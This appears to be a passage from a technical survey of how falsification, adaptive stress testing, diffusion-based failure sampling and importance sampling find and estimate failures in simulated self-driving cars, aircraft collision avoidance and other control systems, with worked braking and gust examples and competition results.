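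Tree search builds the disturbances step by step in a simulator that can restart from a saved state. In a ten-second street scene, the search might save the state after four seconds, when the pedestrian has just reached the kerb, and try many continuations from there without simulating the first four seconds again. Some versions extend the tree towards states that no run has reached yet, while Monte Carlo tree search spends most runs on the branches with the best results so far. This approach suits an "always" requirement because the requirement's robustness value can fall but never rise as a run continues, so a low value reached early cannot be undone by what happens later.

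Gradients are the most efficient guide when they are available. In the braking example, differentiating the gap shows that it shrinks by 15 m for each extra second of delay and by 112.5/a² metres for each unit of lost deceleration. At a delay of 0.7 s and a deceleration of 6 m/s², the margin is 0.75 m, so another 0.05 s of delay reduces it to zero. But this method needs differentiable equations for the software and the physics, so it can't treat the system as a black box, and it is rarely possible for a whole driving system.

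### S-TaLiRo, Breach and their successors

Two toolboxes, Breach (2010) and S-TaLiRo (2011), made these methods widely usable. An engineer supplies a simulation model, a requirement in temporal logic and a permitted range for each input. The toolbox runs the model, calculates robustness values and uses an optimiser to choose the inputs for the next run. Most of the models are in Simulink, a program for building simulations from block diagrams.

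The toolboxes also have to reduce continuous inputs to a manageable list of numbers. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated car with an automatic gearbox. The search sets the throttle at seven points over 50 seconds and the brake at three, and the software draws smooth curves through these values, so each test is a list of ten numbers. The car's speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. Full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards produced a top speed of 119.6 within that time, for a robustness value of 0.4. Full throttle at all seven points produced 120.2, a counterexample with a value of −0.2.

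### Results from the ARCH-COMP competition

Since 2017, researchers have compared falsification tools every year in a competition called ARCH-COMP. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round. The benchmarks include the gearbox model, a line of five cars following one another, a system that stops an F-16 fighter from hitting the ground, and a pacemaker. Each tool gets ten attempts at each requirement, each of up to 1,500 simulations. The organisers replay the reported inputs to check that they break the requirement, where their checking software supports the model.

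The table below covers four requirements for the gearbox model when the tools may choose the shape of the inputs. It shows how many of ten attempts succeeded and the average number of simulations in the successful attempts. ForeSee combines tree search with a method that evolves batches of tests, and Ψ-TaLiRo is a Python version of S-TaLiRo that uses Bayesian optimisation. FReaK uses a surrogate and did not enter the 2026 competition, so its results come from Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*. LLM-Falsifier, from Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, uses a language model to generate each new test. It did not compete, and its creators stopped it after 100 simulations.

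| Requirement | Random sampling | ForeSee | Ψ-TaLiRo | FReaK | LLM-Falsifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed stays below 120 for 20 s | 0 | 8 (473 runs) | 0 | 10 (4.8 runs) | 10 (1 run) |
| Engine stays below 4,750 rpm for 10 s | 10 (7.6 runs) | 7 (52 runs) | 10 (9.7 runs) | 10 (2.1 runs) | 10 (1 run) |
| First gear, once selected, stays selected for 2.5 s | 1 (923 runs) | 10 (34 runs) | 0 | 10 (8.7 runs) | 0 |
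| If the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 s, speed stays below 50 for the first 8 s | 10 (251 runs) | 10 (252 runs) | 9 (545 runs) | 10 (6.2 runs) | 10 (4.7 runs) |

Ψ-TaLiRo's results look worse than they should because its entrants spread a total of 1,500 simulations across all the requirements for a model. Even so, random sampling does surprisingly well, beating ForeSee on the engine-speed requirement and matching it on the last one. It fails on the first requirement because the car exceeds 120 only with nearly full throttle for most of the 20 seconds and hardly any braking. If four throttle values all had to be above 95 out of 100, random sampling would produce such a set about once in 160,000 attempts.

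The best argument for surrogates is how few simulations FReaK needed to find failures. In 2025 it found a failure of the F-16 system in its first simulation on every attempt. The competition's organisers still declared no winner that year, because the tools differed so much and some needed laborious tuning for each requirement. ATheNA, for example, used hints that its team wrote after studying each model, such as aiming for throttle values of 35%, 0% and 50% to break the first-gear requirement. No tool found a failure in SB2, one of the new artificial models.

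The shape of the inputs can matter as much as the search method. In a second version of the contest, inputs must stay constant for several seconds between jumps. Random sampling found a violation of the first-gear requirement in one attempt out of ten with the smooth inputs, but in all ten with the stepped inputs, after an average of 20.5 simulations. CRLFal, which was new in 2026 and trains a neural network to choose inputs, also succeeded every time with the stepped inputs but needed an average of 40.7 simulations.

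### Language models as the search method

Two recent tools replace the optimiser with a language model. GLLMPro, which entered the competition in 2026, prompts GPT-5 for up to eight new tests at a time, giving it the requirement, a description of the inputs and the robustness values so far. LLM-Falsifier prompts its model for one test at a time and also includes what the simulated car did and when it came closest to failing.

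Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues report that LLM-Falsifier ranked first, sometimes in a tie, on 14 of 21 requirements when compared with the 2025 entrants. On six of them, it found a failure in its first simulation every time. An experiment with a smaller model suggests that the method benefits from the language model's existing knowledge, such as that pressing the accelerator makes a car go faster. The model needed 25.2 simulations on average to break the speed limit, and failed in one attempt out of ten, when the prompt described the inputs only as numbered dimensions. With the requirement and names such as "throttle" and "brake" in the prompt, it succeeded every time, after 1.4 simulations on average.

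That doesn't explain every success. On one requirement for a magnet controller, the smaller model found a failure in its first simulation in all ten attempts, even when the prompt left out the names and the requirement. Random sampling never found one. The model may tend to produce tidy inputs, such as the same number for every value, which random sampling almost never produces. An ordinary optimiser could try such inputs first with almost no extra computation. The competition's models are also public, so descriptions of them may have been in the language models' training data.

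Speed is another limitation. With the largest model tested, each step on the gearbox benchmark took about 82 seconds. The method therefore makes most sense when the simulation is slow to run and the inputs have informative names.

### Scenario languages

Throttle and brake values are enough to test a gearbox, but testing a driving system also requires streets and other road users. Scenic, a programming language developed at the University of California, Berkeley, describes a whole family of such situations in a few lines. The braking example could look like this:

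```
param map = localPath('town.xodr')
model scenic.domains.driving.model

param delay = VerifaiRange(0.3, 0.8)
param deceleration = VerifaiRange(5, 8)

ego = new Car with speed 15
new Pedestrian ahead of ego by Range(25, 35),
    with regionContainedIn road
require (distance to intersection) > 50
```

The first two lines load a street map and a driving vocabulary. The word "ego" marks the car under test, which Scenic places at a random position on the road with a speed of 15 m/s. A pedestrian stands in the road 25 to 35 m ahead. The last line discards any scene within 50 m of an intersection. Each time the program runs, Scenic draws new random values until it finds a scene that satisfies all the conditions, then passes it to a simulator.

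The two lines with "VerifaiRange" let VerifAI, a testing toolkit from the same university, choose the delay and deceleration based on the results of earlier runs. Scenic draws the pedestrian's distance with fixed probabilities. After each simulation, a monitor calculates the robustness value and returns it to VerifAI's sampler. A cross-entropy sampler would soon draw mostly long delays and weak braking. The engineer can switch to another search method without rewriting the scenario.

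Scenic programs still spell out how a scene comes about, whereas OpenSCENARIO DSL lets engineers describe only what should happen. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) presents RoadLogic, a tool that turns these descriptions into simulations. In the paper's example, one car starts 10 to 20 m behind another in the same lane, moves left to overtake, and ends 5 to 10 m ahead in the original lane. RoadLogic uses a logic solver to find a sequence of manoeuvres that fits the description, and a motion planner then turns the sequence into realistic paths. A monitor rejects any simulation that doesn't match the description. According to its creators, the tool produces suitable simulations within minutes.

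### Failures found in a complete driving system

Gearbox models are small, so results on them may not carry over to real driving software. In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) tested version 7.0 of Baidu Apollo, an open-source self-driving system, and focused on the part that plans the car's path. They studied the code to see how the planner moves between situations such as following a lane and stopping at a sign. They found 80 possible transitions, of which 30 were suitable for testing. They then added one other vehicle, which could start in different positions around the car and speed up, slow down or change lanes.

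These combinations gave the researchers 712 starting scenarios. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly makes random changes to a group of tests and keeps the most promising, expanded them to 20,635 test cases. In 520 of these, about 2.5%, the car collided with something, stopped for too long or failed to complete its task. The researchers traced these failures to 15 causes.

Two of the collisions closely resemble the braking example. The car reliably detected a stopped vehicle only within about 20 m, but braking at its maximum of 6 m/s², it should have stopped in about 6.5 m. It hit the vehicle because the software that smooths the car's path prevented it from braking that hard. Analysing the brakes or the detection distance alone would not have revealed this.

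At least 407 of the 520 failures involved no collision, so a tester who checked only for collisions would have missed them. In one case, the car had to change lanes to reach its destination, and the planner allowed this only if the centres of the two lanes were less than 3.8 m apart. They were 3.88 m apart, so the car never got there and never reported the problem. In another, the car changed its route just after its front end crossed the line at a stop sign. The planner no longer recognised the stop sign, but the virtual wall it had placed there remained, and the car waited forever.

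Kim and colleagues guided their search with a score that combines three averages, rather than with robustness values. The averages are of the car's distance to the other vehicle, its distance from the centre of the lane and the difference between its direction and the lane's. An average can hide a brief near miss that a minimum would reveal. But the score also rewards erratic driving when no collision is close, which may help reveal other kinds of failure. The search also relied on knowledge of the planner's code, so the study is better evidence for gray-box testing than for pure black-box search.

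### Language models that write scenarios

Kim and colleagues could vary only what they had built into their scenarios, which allowed just one other vehicle. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, by Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), takes a more open-ended approach to testing robots that move among obstacles. An obstacle may be harmless unless others stand in particular places, and listing all such arrangements by hand is impossible.

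In one system, a language model reads the requirements and descriptions of the robot and its surroundings, then writes a scenario as structured text that a simulator can load. A second language model criticises the scenario, and the system revises it before running the simulation. If the results suggest an unusual and revealing case, the first model writes similar scenarios. Otherwise, it writes a different kind of scenario. Both models run on a laptop, so a company doesn't have to send confidential designs to an outside provider.

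Hodge and colleagues report that this approach found more edge cases and hazards than the methods they compared it with. They also group the failures by their measurements and written descriptions, which helps engineers see what they have in common. A second model is a useful check on unrealistic scenarios, but two language models trained on similar text may well overlook the same dangers. A language model's convincing description of a scenario also doesn't establish how often it occurs.

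### When robustness values mislead

Guided search works only if lower robustness values lead towards a failure, and sometimes they don't. In the competition's first-gear requirement, for example, a car is either in first gear or it isn't, so the robustness value stays at a fixed level, such as 0.5, across large regions of the search. A test that almost causes an early gear change scores the same as one that comes nowhere near it. LLM-Falsifier failed on this requirement in all ten attempts.

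Engineers can add their own hints to guide the search. For the first-gear requirement, ATheNA's entrants ignored the robustness value and used only their hand-written score, but the tool succeeded in only five of ten attempts in 2026. To give its neural network more detailed feedback, CRLFal calculates how much the system's behaviour at each step contributes to a violation and rewards the network accordingly.

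Minimum and maximum also create sharp changes. Suppose a car passes one pedestrian at 1.0 m and another at 1.1 m. The robustness value is 1.0 m, and it doesn't change at all if the car moves closer to the second pedestrian and passes at 1.05 m. Corso and colleagues describe smooth approximations that take both distances into account. One common formula replaces the minimum of a and b with

−(1/k) ln(e^(−ka) + e^(−kb))

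where a larger k gives a closer approximation. With k = 10, the two distances of 1.0 m and 1.1 m give 0.97 m, and this figure falls if either pedestrian comes closer. But because it is always slightly too low, it can drop below zero when the car hasn't hit anyone. The tester still has to check each apparent failure with the exact minimum.

Mismatched units cause a different problem. The last requirement in the competition table has the form "if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm, the speed stays below 50". To break it, a test must keep the engine slow and still make the car go fast. "If A, then B" means "not A, or B", so the robustness value is

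max(highest rpm − 3,000, 50 − highest speed)

Suppose the engine reaches 4,000 rpm and the car's speed reaches 45. The two values are 1,000 and 5, so the maximum is 1,000. Because this maximum comes from the engine value alone, the search will lower the engine speed, even if this also slows the car and makes a failure less likely.

Dividing each quantity by its typical range would help, but testers may not know the ranges beforehand. ForeSee avoids comparing the quantities directly by improving one part of the formula at a time and checking only whether the others hold. For this requirement, however, it had no visible benefit over random sampling in 2026, needing 252 simulations on average compared with 251.

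Long lists of disturbances make all of these problems worse. Using ten control points instead of thousands of separate values makes a search possible, but it excludes any failure that depends on a quick tap of the brake between two points. Adding points would bring such failures into the search but make them harder to find.

A search that minimizes the robustness value also tends towards extreme cases. In the braking example it ends at the longest delay and the weakest braking, and in a street scene it may end with a pedestrian who sprints straight at the car. Adaptive stress testing, a method that grew out of work on aircraft collision avoidance, therefore also accounts for how likely the disturbances are.

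## The case for looking first for the likeliest failures

A search that may choose any disturbance can make almost any robot fail. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the robot car's lane at the last moment. No driving software could avoid that crash, so engineers learn little from it. Lee and colleagues argue that testers should look first for the failures caused by the most likely disturbances.

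### The likeliest failure in the braking example

Suppose the delay follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 s and a standard deviation of 0.1 s. The deceleration, independently, has a mean of 7 m/s² and a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s². The likelihood of a pair then depends only on its distance D from the average pair, counted in standard deviations:

D² = ((t − 0.5)/0.1)² + ((a − 7)/0.5)²

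The probability density is proportional to e^(−D²/2), so the most likely failure is the point on the border t = 2 − 7.5/a with the smallest D. It lies near a delay of 0.71 s and a deceleration of 5.8 m/s², about 3.2 standard deviations from the normal values. A search guided only by robustness values ends at the worst corner (0.8 s and 5 m/s²), which is 5 standard deviations away and has a density roughly 1,800 times lower.

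An ordinary optimiser can search for the most likely failure if the tester changes the score it optimises. Corso and colleagues describe a score that equals the robustness value while runs succeed and −p(x) once they fail, so the search continues after the first failure towards more likely ones. The tester can instead subtract λp(x) from the robustness value for every run. This score is often easier to optimise, but the tester has to choose the weight λ.

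### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing builds the disturbances one step at a time. At each step a program picks a disturbance, the simulator advances, and the program receives a reward. The program uses reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method, to search for the sequence with the highest total reward. Engineers often use reinforcement learning to train robots, but here it trains the program that picks the disturbances.

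The reward has three parts:

- R_E, a fixed bonus, if the run ends in a failure
- −d if the run ends without a failure, where d measures how far it was from one
- log p(x | s) at every earlier step, where p(x | s) is the likelihood of disturbance x in the current state s

The likelihood of a run is the product of the likelihoods of its steps, so its logarithm is the sum of the steps' log-likelihoods. Adding up the step rewards therefore gives the run's log-likelihood, and the failure with the highest total is the most likely one.

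This works only if the bonus is large enough. In the braking example, the log-likelihood is −D²/2, apart from a constant, and d is the final gap in metres:

| Run | Delay (s) | Deceleration (m/s²) | Log-likelihood | Total if R_E = 0 | Total if R_E = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average conditions | 0.5 | 7.0 | 0 | −6.4 | −6.4 |
| Stops 3.7 m short | 0.6 | 6.5 | −1.0 | −4.7 | −4.7 |
| Likeliest failure | 0.712 | 5.82 | −5.0 | −5.0 | 95.0 |
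| Worst corner | 0.8 | 5.0 | −12.5 | −12.5 | 87.5 |

Without a bonus for collisions, a run in which the car stops safely ranks above every collision. A bonus of 100 puts every collision above every safe stop, and the collisions are then ranked by likelihood.

Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search and, because the simulator's state was hidden, chose only a random seed at each step. The same seeds always produce the same run, so the program can return to any earlier moment by replaying them from the start. At each moment it has visited before, it picks the seed with the highest value of

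Q + c √(ln N / n)

where Q is the average reward collected after choosing that seed, N is the number of visits to that moment, and n is the number of times the program has tried the seed there. The second term favours seeds with few trials, and c sets how strongly.

There are too many seeds to try them all, so the program adds a new one only while the number already tried is below kN^α, where N is the number of visits. With the study's values, k = 0.5 and α = 0.85, it has tried about 25 seeds after 100 visits. When it reaches a new moment, it finishes the run with random seeds and updates the averages along the path. Because similar seeds produce unrelated disturbances, the program can't make small changes, such as having a pedestrian walk slightly faster, and can only keep the promising beginning of a run and draw new seeds for the rest.

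### Near mid-air collisions with ACAS X

Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to replace an older collision avoidance system called TCAS. Both systems tell pilots to climb, descend or hold their altitude when another aircraft comes too close. The simulated sensors had no noise, and the pilots obeyed a first instruction after five seconds and later ones after three. Otherwise, the search controlled how the pilots flew. In simulations with two aircraft, the likelihoods came from a statistical model based on radar recordings of US airspace.

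The researchers searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 simulated runs for each, and found near mid-air collisions in 18 of them. They also searched 100 encounters between three aircraft, with 1,000 runs for each, and found near mid-air collisions in 25. Random sampling found none in the two-aircraft encounters with the same computing time.

They sorted the failures by hand. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude before a pilot had responded to an instruction to climb. That pilot's aircraft was now the lower one, so climbing took it towards the other. Other failures involved a fast turn combined with a fast descent, a pilot who at first flew against the instruction, or a sudden climb or dive just before the aircraft passed each other.

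The search exposed a design flaw in encounters between three aircraft. ACAS X coordinated aircraft in pairs, and in rare cases all three received conflicting messages. The system then told them all to keep the same climb rate, so they drew closer without gaining any vertical separation. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it, but the result is still good evidence that the method can find real design faults.

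Lee and colleagues compared the two systems by running two simulators side by side with the same seeds and rewarding the search when one system failed and the other didn't. They searched 2,700 starting situations and kept the ten best runs from each. Only ACAS X failed in 28 of these 27,000 runs, which came from 10 starting situations. When they reversed the roles, only TCAS failed in 39 runs, from 22 starting situations.

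These counts cover only the failures the search found, so they don't measure how often each system fails. But they agree in direction with separate large simulations, in which ACAS X reduced the probability of a near mid-air collision by 17% to 54%, depending on the set of encounters.

The individual runs were more useful to designers than the totals. ACAS X tends to warn pilots later than TCAS, which reduces unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when an aircraft is climbing or descending very fast. Earlier warnings would prevent some of these failures but cause more alerts in ordinary flight. Whether to make that change depends on how often pilots fly this way, so designers need likelihoods as well as counterexamples. RTCA, an aviation standards organisation, accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS in September 2018, and the stress tests contributed to the case for certification.

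The method also applies to failures other than collisions. *Algorithms for Efficient Validation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, 2021) adapts it to software that predicts an aircraft's path from a list of waypoints. The software returns a result only after it has the whole list, so the search gets no feedback until then.

### A car at a pedestrian crossing

In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) simulated a car approaching a crossing at 25 mph. The search controlled the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed. In the disturbance model, pedestrians held their course on average.

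In one scenario, the most likely failure needed almost no disturbance. A pedestrian started 4 m from the centre of the car's lane and walked nearly straight ahead at a normal pace, and the car hit them. The driving software ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road, so the fix was to make it account for people beyond the kerb. The researchers already knew about this weakness, so the study demonstrates the method more than it reveals a new flaw.

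Koren and colleagues compared tree search with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network chooses the disturbances. The network found a likelier failure in all three scenarios. They also report that it needed far fewer simulator steps, 800,000 instead of 491 million in the first scenario, but they multiplied the tree-search figures by 100 to represent repeated searches. A single tree search took about 4.9 million steps on average to find a collision in the first scenario. In the scenario with the distant pedestrian, it took only about 18,500, far fewer than the network used. Unlike the tree search, the network had access to the simulator's state.

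### One kind of failure can hide the others

In the other two scenarios of that study, the pedestrian turned towards the car and was to blame for the collision, so the designers learned nothing about how to improve the car. A search for the likeliest failure can return such cases repeatedly, because likelihood alone doesn't exclude them.

In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) simulated two cars and two pedestrians and searched for 25 failures. In all 25, a pedestrian came too close to a car that had already stopped. When they added a reward for runs that differed from earlier ones, 15 of the 25 failures were still of this kind. In four others, the leading car braked too little for a pedestrian, and in the remaining six, the second car came too close to the first.

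They also tried counting a collision as a failure only if the car had broken the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for long enough beforehand. The search then found a collision in which sensor errors caused the car to drive into a pedestrian without stopping. This definition of failure filters out collisions the car could not have prevented, but it makes the results depend on those rules and on the values the tester chooses for them.

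### Diffusion-based failure sampling

Another reply is to stop looking for a single best failure and draw many from the whole range. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, aim for samples from

p*(x) ∝ 1{f(x) ∉ ψ} p(x)

The distribution over failures is the original disturbance model with all the successful runs removed. Samples from it should include likelier failures more often, but unlikely ones should also appear sometimes. In one test problem, failures lie in two separate corners that are equally likely. An optimiser may find failures in only one corner, while a good sampler returns failures from both about equally often.

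The method uses a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators. The network learns to remove random noise from examples, here sequences of disturbances, and can then turn pure noise into a new sequence. It also takes a target robustness value as input, so the tester can request runs that come closer to failure.

Training proceeds in rounds because there are few failures to learn from at first. The program draws disturbances from p(x), simulates them, and sets a threshold so that the lowest 30% or 50% of robustness values fall below it. The network trains on the runs below the threshold. The program then uses the network to generate new disturbances meant to give robustness values between the threshold and failure, simulates them, and lowers the threshold again. The rounds end when the threshold reaches failure.

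Delecki and colleagues compared this with adaptive stress testing and a version of the cross-entropy method. The table covers a simulated lunar lander that must touch down on a pad and an F-16 system that must avoid the ground. The tests disturbed the sensor readings with 400 numbers for the lander and 1,200 for the F-16. As a reference set, the researchers collected 1,000 failures of each system by random sampling, which took two billion runs for the lander, or about 520 days on one processor core. The last column shows how many of the reference failures had a generated failure nearby.

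| System | Method | New runs that failed | Reference failures matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | Diffusion | 67% | 88% |
| Lunar lander | Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 3% |
| Lunar lander | Cross-entropy | 0% | None |
| F-16 | Diffusion | 69% | 98% |
| F-16 | Adaptive stress testing | 41% | 0.2% |
| F-16 | Cross-entropy | 42% | 34% |

The low match for adaptive stress testing is expected, since the method is designed to find one likely failure. Its 91% on the lander is the best result for a tester who needs only one. But an engineer who saw only those runs would have a very incomplete picture of how the lander fails.

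Later work extends the method to traffic. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), Wang, Schlichting and colleagues trained a diffusion model that generates varied failures at a four-way intersection from any starting arrangement of vehicles. Diffusion models can still miss whole groups of failures. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) first used one model trained on unbalanced data from four traffic scenarios. That model overlooked failures involving vehicles from some of the roads, so the final method uses a separate model for each scenario.

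### Results on a commercial truck

Most of these studies used simple driving software, but *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial planner for self-driving trucks. In the simulated scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck while errors distort the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Random sampling found no collisions in 2,000 runs. After training, adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs, and diffusion did so in 3.1%.

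Diffusion, the less productive method, found likelier failures. The average log-likelihood was about −1,491 for diffusion and −2,870 for adaptive stress testing, even though adaptive stress testing explicitly rewards likelihood. Part of the gap may come from timing, because the total stops growing when the truck crashes. Settings also mattered, since the average ranged from about −1,200 to −7,500 as the researchers varied them in a preliminary trial. A search therefore returns only the likeliest failure it has found, and a better search may find a far likelier one.

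Adaptive stress testing was also cheaper, at about 2 cents of computing per collision compared with 52 cents for diffusion, but its collisions resembled one another. Warner and colleagues attributed five of diffusion's nine collisions to the planner. To avoid the other four, the truck would have needed to brake harder than it physically could.

### When the disturbance model is wrong

The accuracy of the ranking depends on the accuracy of the probability model. If the standard deviation of the delay in the braking example is 0.05 s instead of 0.1 s, the most likely failure moves to a delay of about 0.57 s and a deceleration of about 5.2 m/s². Engineers would then worry mainly about slippery roads, whereas under the first model they would also worry about slow reactions. Assuming that delay and deceleration are independent is also risky, since rain could both delay detection and make the road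 slippery. With a correlation of −0.5 between them, the probability density at the original most likely failure becomes about six times higher.

Lee and colleagues ran into this problem with ACAS X. Some of the failures they found involved an aircraft suddenly climbing or diving towards another. They judged these to be even rarer than their model predicted, because real pilots receive an early warning about nearby traffic, which the simulator left out. The search also held each starting position fixed, so the likelihood of a run did not include how likely the aircraft were to get into that position. In one failure, it was unclear whether they could have reached it at all.

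Advocates can reply that a ranking needs less accuracy than a probability. If a model overestimates the probability of every failure by a factor of ten, the ranking stays the same. A tester who doesn't use a model also makes a judgment about what is likely when limiting the delay to between 0.3 and 0.8 s.

Warner and colleagues treat their error model as the worst that a specification allows, instead of measuring a real sensor. For a vehicle 50 m ahead, the model's errors in the forward direction have a standard deviation of 2 m. A sensor that meets the specification should make smaller errors, so they expect the truck to be at least as safe with it as in the tests. This accounts for the size of the errors but not their pattern. The model centres errors on the true position at every step, whereas a misaligned sensor is wrong in the same direction each time. Steady errors like these caused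 the failures in the lunar lander tests. Under a model of independent errors, a long run of errors in one direction is extremely unlikely, even if one loose bracket would produce it.

### Minor collisions and the total risk

Looking for the most likely failure also favours minor ones. The point at 0.71 s and 5.8 m/s² lies on the border between success and failure, so the car barely touches the pedestrian. In the worst corner, it hits them at 6.7 m/s. Adaptive stress testing, as Lee and colleagues formulated it, ignores this difference in severity once both count as failures.

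The tester can correct this by changing the requirement. If only impacts at 5 m/s or more count as failures, the likeliest failure has a delay of about 0.78 s and a deceleration of about 5.4 m/s². Its probability density is about 37 times lower than that of the lightest touch, but an engineer might reasonably fix it first.

Even a perfect ranking of failures doesn't show how often the robot fails overall. The density of one ACAS X failure, 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, describes only one exact sequence of movements, and a vast number of slightly different sequences also end in a near mid-air collision. In about six million simulated encounters, the probability of a near mid-air collision with ACAS X in use was roughly 1.7 in 10,000.

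## The case for estimating how often the system fails

Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020) say in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* that it is trivial to show that a self-driving car can fail in a city. Suppose one car hits a pedestrian in one out of a thousand emergencies, and another in one out of a million. A search could find a counterexample for each car, and no sound proof could show that either never hits a pedestrian. A regulator deciding which car to allow on the road needs to know the two rates.

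O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, add that "correct" driving is hard to define. If a car runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck and endangers nobody, it has broken a rule but may have done the right thing. They prefer to estimate the probability of an accident in ordinary traffic.

A failure rate also reflects what a car does before an emergency begins. A test that starts with another vehicle already cutting in measures only the car's reaction. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, want a car to get credit for staying out of other drivers' blind spots and so having fewer cut-ins to react to.

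In the braking example, with the normal distributions from the previous section, about 1 in 1,200 encounters ends in a collision. To turn that into a risk per mile, engineers would also need to know how often a pedestrian steps out 30 m ahead.

### What plain simulation costs

The obvious way to estimate a failure probability P is to draw disturbances from the model p(x), run the simulator N times and divide the number of failures by N. This is plain Monte Carlo simulation. Each run counts as 1 or 0, with variance P(1 − P), so the average of N runs has variance P(1 − P)/N. Taking the square root and dividing by P gives the relative standard error, the typical size of the random error as a share of the true value:

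√((1 − P) / (N P))

For small P this is close to 1/√(NP), where NP is the expected number of failures. Reducing the error to 10% therefore takes about 100 failures, however rare they are. If P is one in a million, that requires about 100 million runs, which would take one processor more than three years at one second per run. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the general rule that a probability of 10⁻ʳ needs about 10ʳ⁺² runs.

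The less often a robot fails, the more plain simulation runs it takes to estimate its failure rate. Before Warner and colleagues turned to guided methods, they ran plain simulations of both the commercial truck planner and a simple textbook driver model. The textbook model collided in 40.1% of runs, and about 150 runs would be enough to measure that rate to within 10%. The commercial planner never collided in 2,000 runs, so those runs gave no estimate except zero.

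### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws disturbances from a different distribution, q(x), that produces failures more often, and then corrects for the exaggeration. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the failure probability unchanged:

P_fail = ∫ 1{f(x) ∉ ψ} p(x) dx = ∫ 1{f(x) ∉ ψ} · [p(x)/q(x)] · q(x) dx

The last expression is an average over disturbances drawn from q. The tester therefore runs N simulations with disturbances from q, adds up the weights p(x)/q(x) of the runs that fail, and divides by N. If q produces a certain disturbance a thousand times as often as p does, each failure that disturbance causes counts as a thousandth of a failure.

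Suppose a drone hits a wall whenever a sideways gust exceeds 4.75, where gusts follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The failure probability is about 0.000001. Now draw the gusts from a normal distribution centred on 4.75 instead. Half of the runs end in a crash, and the weight of a gust x is

p(x)/q(x) = e^(−4.75x + 11.28)

A crash at a gust of 4.75 counts as 0.0000126, one at 5 as 0.0000038, and one at 6 as 0.00000003. The average over all runs, with safe runs counting as zero, is one in a million. The variance of a single weighted result is about 5.4 times the square of that average, so a relative standard error of 10% requires 5.4/0.01, or about 540 runs, compared with 100 million in plain simulation.

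In theory, a tester could get P_fail exactly from a single run by choosing q to be the distribution over failures that diffusion-based sampling tries to imitate, because every weight would then equal P_fail. But writing down that distribution in full requires already knowing P_fail.

### When the sampler misses some of the failures

Suppose a second wall is added, so that gusts below −4.75 also cause a crash. The true failure probability doubles to about two in a million. The sampler centred on 4.75 produces a gust below −4.75 about once in 10²¹ draws, so the 540 runs will still give an estimate of one in a million. The calculated standard error will still be about 10%, and no one could tell from the results that the estimate leaves out half of the risk.

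The estimate is still statistically unbiased, which requires only that q(x) be above zero wherever a failure can occur. Averaged over endless repetitions of the test, it would be right, because a leftward gust would very occasionally be drawn, with a weight of about 500 trillion. In a test of 540 runs, that one crash would produce a "probability" of nearly a trillion.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to harmful language model output, calls this problem "under-coverage". *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) includes a test problem with three separate groups of failures. A sampler that rarely produced extreme values missed the third group and gave a biased estimate, while one with heavier tails did much better.

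If the tester knows about both walls, drawing half of the gusts around 4.75 and half around −4.75 gives the correct total, again with about 540 runs. Otherwise, the tester can limit the weights by drawing a share ε of the gusts from the original model p. No weight can then exceed 1/ε, so with ε = 0.5 a surprise crash counts at most double. This prevents absurd results but doesn't find the second wall, because a leftward crash would still occur only once in about two million runs.

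Long sequences of disturbances make the weights a problem, because the weight of a run is the product of the ratios at every step. If each of 200 disturbances is 20% more likely under q than under p, the ratios multiply to a factor of nearly 10¹⁶, and a few runs can dominate the average.

### The cross-entropy method and splitting

Testers rarely know in advance where the failures lie, so they need a way to find a good sampler. The cross-entropy method, which is also used for search, can find one if the program weights the runs it keeps. The weights shift the new distribution towards likely failures instead of extreme ones.

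With one wall, the program might start from the standard normal distribution, draw 1,000 gusts and keep the strongest 10%, those above about 1.28. Their average is 1.76, so it centres the next batch there. The centre then moves to about 3.32, 4.80 and 4.95, where the program stops. It has used four batches of 1,000 runs to find a sampler as efficient as the one centred on 4.75. With two walls, though, the program could still settle on only one of them.

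Corso (2021), in *Algorithms for black-box safety validation*, let the sampler depend on the current state of the simulation, such as the pedestrian's position. This was more efficient than ordinary importance sampling, but it becomes difficult when there are very many possible states.

Splitting takes a different route and breaks one rare event into several common ones. For the drone, a program could use these levels:

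| Level | Gust above | Chance of reaching it from the level before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 10% |
| 2 | 2.33 | 10% |
| 3 | 3.09 | 10% |
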